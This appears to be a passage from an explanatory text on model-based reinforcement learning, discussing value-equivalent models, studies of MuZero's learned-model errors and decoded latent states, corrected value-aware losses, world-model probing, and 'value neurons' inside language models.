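Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if the Bellman update gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

As the previous section noted, swapping the bridge for a place that always gives a reward of 6 leaves the Q-values at S unchanged. A value-equivalent model can contain exactly this mistake:

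| Model | Result of "forward" from B | Reward | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | goal with probability 0.8, river with 0.2 | +10 or −10 | 6 |
| Learned | goal for certain | +6 | 6 |

Because the goal and the river both have value 0, the two models give the same values for every policy, and a robot that plans with the learned model correctly takes the detour. The learned model would explain this choice by saying that the bridge is safe but reaching the goal that way gives less reward. This explanation describes the robot's calculation accurately, but it is wrong about the bridge.

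We can rule out the learned model by adding to the set a function v that is 1 in the river and 0 elsewhere. The calculation at B then gives 6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 6.18 with the true model and 6 with the learned one. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one is left, provided it was a candidate to begin with. For a task with six states, three actions and known rewards, three suitable policies and six suitable functions are enough to identify the true model.

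The function that picks out the river expresses the question "How likely is a fall?" in mathematical form. A model trained only on values can get those values right and still give the wrong probability of a fall.

### How MuZero's errors grow

The best-known agent with a model of this kind is MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. One network turns the present observation into an internal code, a second predicts the next code and reward after an action, and a third computes a policy and a value from each code. MuZero uses these networks to search possible sequences of actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that planning in the model is meant to be equivalent to planning in the real environment, without modelling every pixel. Training therefore compares predicted rewards, values and policies with targets,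 but has no target for the next code. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a modest smoothness assumption, that reducing a variant of this training loss also moves the model towards value equivalence for the agent's own policy.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in versions without randomness. It then ran the same actions through the model and the real environment and compared the discounted rewards. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, no longer than the sequences MuZero had trained on.

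The researchers tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four in the other two tasks. In all three tasks, the model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. As with the taxi predictors, contrastive explanations therefore have to rely on some of the least accurate forecasts.

Models were also most accurate for the agent's policy from the same stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. This pattern was less evident in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few to show a difference.

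Next, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, which normally steers the search towards actions to which that network gives high probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search relied on the model alone. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true environment. They conclude that the guidance keeps the search where the model is more accurate. A MuZero agent's strong performance is therefore weak evidence that its model is accurate for actions its policy network rates as unlikely.

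It is also unclear how much a particular action depends on the search. In He and colleagues' three tasks, MuZero performed substantially better with planning than when it sampled actions directly from the policy network. But an earlier study they describe, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), found that in most domains planning at test time added little to the policy network. If the policy network alone would have chosen the same action, the model's forecast may have played no part in the choice. An analyst can check this by running the agent with and without the search.

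### Turning MuZero's codes into pictures

Comparing rewards, as He and colleagues did, doesn't show what the predicted states look like. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network that turns each code into a picture of the game. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and had its model predict up to 20 steps ahead without seeing the real game.

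In the board games, the pictures were good for the first few predicted steps but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, the errors were larger, especially for small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts. The model had been trained to predict only five steps ahead. The pictures were also worse for states from early in training, which the final agent no longer encounters. Even with no prediction, the board-game pictures had stones in the wrong places, and in the Atari pictures bricks, ghosts and the ball were blurry or missing.

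When an object is missing from a decoded picture, the code may have lost it or the decoder may be unable to draw it. In Breakout, the decoder often left out the ball even for the present state. Yet this agent averaged about 359 points, which would hardly be possible if its code contained nothing about the ball's position. The ball covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely affects the decoder's training error. An object's presence in these pictures is therefore stronger evidence about the code than its absence.

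Guei and colleagues also examined the search. In one Gomoku position, it continued after Black had won, and White then completed five in a row too. The value still correctly favoured Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. An explanation that presented such a sequence as the agent's expected line of play would show an impossible game with a correct value.

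They argue that MuZero plays well despite these errors because the search averages many values. Suppose an action is worth 6 and the search produces the estimates 9, 4, 7 and 4. Each is wrong, but their average is 6. The search uses this average, so an explanation should quote it rather than the value at a single point in the search. Averaging helps only if some estimates are too high and others too low. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps greatly reduced the error, but in Pong it had no significant effect because the errors tended to have the same sign.

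Longer searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations. This fits the idea that averaging over simulations can't always make up for an inaccurate model.

### Correcting the training loss

One response to these problems is to correct how such models learn. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that losses like MuZero's can favour the wrong model when the model predicts random outcomes. The paper calls a loss calibrated if minimising it can't lead to a wrong solution when a correct one is available.

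In a simple version, training draws one outcome from the model and one from the real environment, and the loss is the squared difference between their values. Let the goal be worth 10 and the river −10. For each model of the bridge, the average loss is as follows:

| Model's prediction | Average loss | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal with probability 0.8, river with 0.2 | 128 | 64 |
| Goal for certain | 80 | 80 |
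| A made-up state worth 6, for certain | 64 | 64 |

The correct model has the highest loss because its randomly sampled outcomes often differ from the real ones. Training with this loss would make the robot's model overestimate the probability that the bridge holds. The loss can be corrected by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. The correct model then has a lower loss than the one in which the bridge never fails.

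However, it only ties with the model that predicts a made-up state. Calibration in this sense makes the average value right but doesn't require the predicted states to exist. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model, the kind MuZero normally uses, can be enough for correct one-step values in a random environment. In the bridge example, the last row is such a model, and it can't represent a choice between two outcomes. The researchers found that random models can still improve performance in some environments. They recommend learning the value function with a separate, standard loss, because even the corrected loss doesn't ensure the right value for each state.

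### Training models to predict observations

A more direct remedy is to train the model to predict what the agent will see. This seems to do little harm to MuZero's performance. Guei and colleagues' agents scored slightly higher with the decoder in both board games, much higher in Ms. Pac-Man, and slightly lower in Breakout and Pong. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* had also found that a loss for reconstructing observations left MuZero's performance about the same and made its model more accurate. But an agent trained with a decoder learns different codes, so its pictures don't explain an agent trained without one.

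DreamerV3, a widely used agent, has a decoder from the start. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), its model predicts future codes that are partly random, and decoder networks reconstruct the observations. A model like this can produce a safe crossing of the bridge in some samples and a fall in others, but the analyst still has to check whether it produces falls one time in five.

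Reconstruction has its own drawbacks. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that it may preserve detail irrelevant to planning. *World Models* (2026) lists collapse, where a network gives different observations the same code, as an open problem. If a robot's network gave the bridge and the detour the same code, no decoder could tell them apart.

Researchers can also look for particular facts in a model's hidden layers. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that predict the screens of Breakout and Pong. Simple linear formulas could recover the positions of objects and the score from the hidden layers of both models. When Zhang shifted the hidden-layer activations in the directions these formulas identified, the models' predictions changed correspondingly. This is good evidence that the models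 use the information to make predictions. It doesn't show that the agent's actions depend on those predictions. Testing that would require changing the predictions and observing whether the agent acts differently.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* treats helping an agent act as a stronger test of a model than probing its hidden layers or judging how realistic its images look. That is reasonable for building agents but not enough for explaining them, because, as MuZero shows, a model can help an agent win while predicting positions that can't occur.

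### Value estimates inside language models

A language model usually has no critic after training, but it may contain something similar. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the finished answer will be correct. They trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate this value from a language model's hidden layer. They then removed most of the probe's inputs and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons, which they call "value neurons", were enough to estimate the value.

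Before the model had written anything, the probe was moderately good at predicting whether it would solve a problem. At the end of an answer, the probe's score stayed mostly above 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Success at this test shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore set 1 per cent of the neurons in one layer of a small open model to zero and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They repeated this for four layers and for several ways of choosing the neurons:

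| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that a probe for predicting the next token relied on | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

In one of these layers, setting the value neurons to zero also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests, but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward, but call the evidence preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activity.

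The second possibility is serious because accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent in one layer, which looks more like general damage than the loss of an estimate of success. The results on factual recall don't rule out such damage, because factual answers are usually short and give errors less room to build up than long calculations do.

A better test would raise or lower the activity of these neurons within its normal range. If the model uses them as a value estimate, lowering their activity halfway through a sound solution should make it more likely to check its work or try another method, and raising it during a bad solution should make the model carry on. If both changes only cause more mistakes, the neurons matter to the model's reasoning, but there is no good reason to treat them as its estimate of success.
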